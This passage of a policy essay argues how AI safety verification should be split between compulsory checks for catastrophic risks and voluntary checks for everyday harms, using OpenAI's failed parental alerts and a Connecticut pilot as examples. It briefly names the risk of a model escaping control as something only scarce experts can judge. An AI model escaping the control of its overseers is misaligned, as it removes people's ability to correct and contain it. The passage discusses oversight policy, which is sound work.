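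There is a case for beginning with catastrophes. Waiting for evidence from accidents is least acceptable for these harms, and the few people able to study them have limited time. Outsiders can also investigate many everyday harms without a licence, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did with trial accounts. Fathom would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for other harms to people and property. In May, Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in which the state sets safety outcomes and independent experts check whether products meet them.

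But trial accounts could not show why OpenAI's alerts failed to arrive, and voluntary verification would not help if OpenAI declined it. Checking a parental alert also requires expertise that is much less scarce than the expertise needed to judge whether a model could escape control. An auditor with a few weeks and access to OpenAI's records could count how many messages the software flagged, how many of those the reviewers approved, and how long each alert took to reach a parent.
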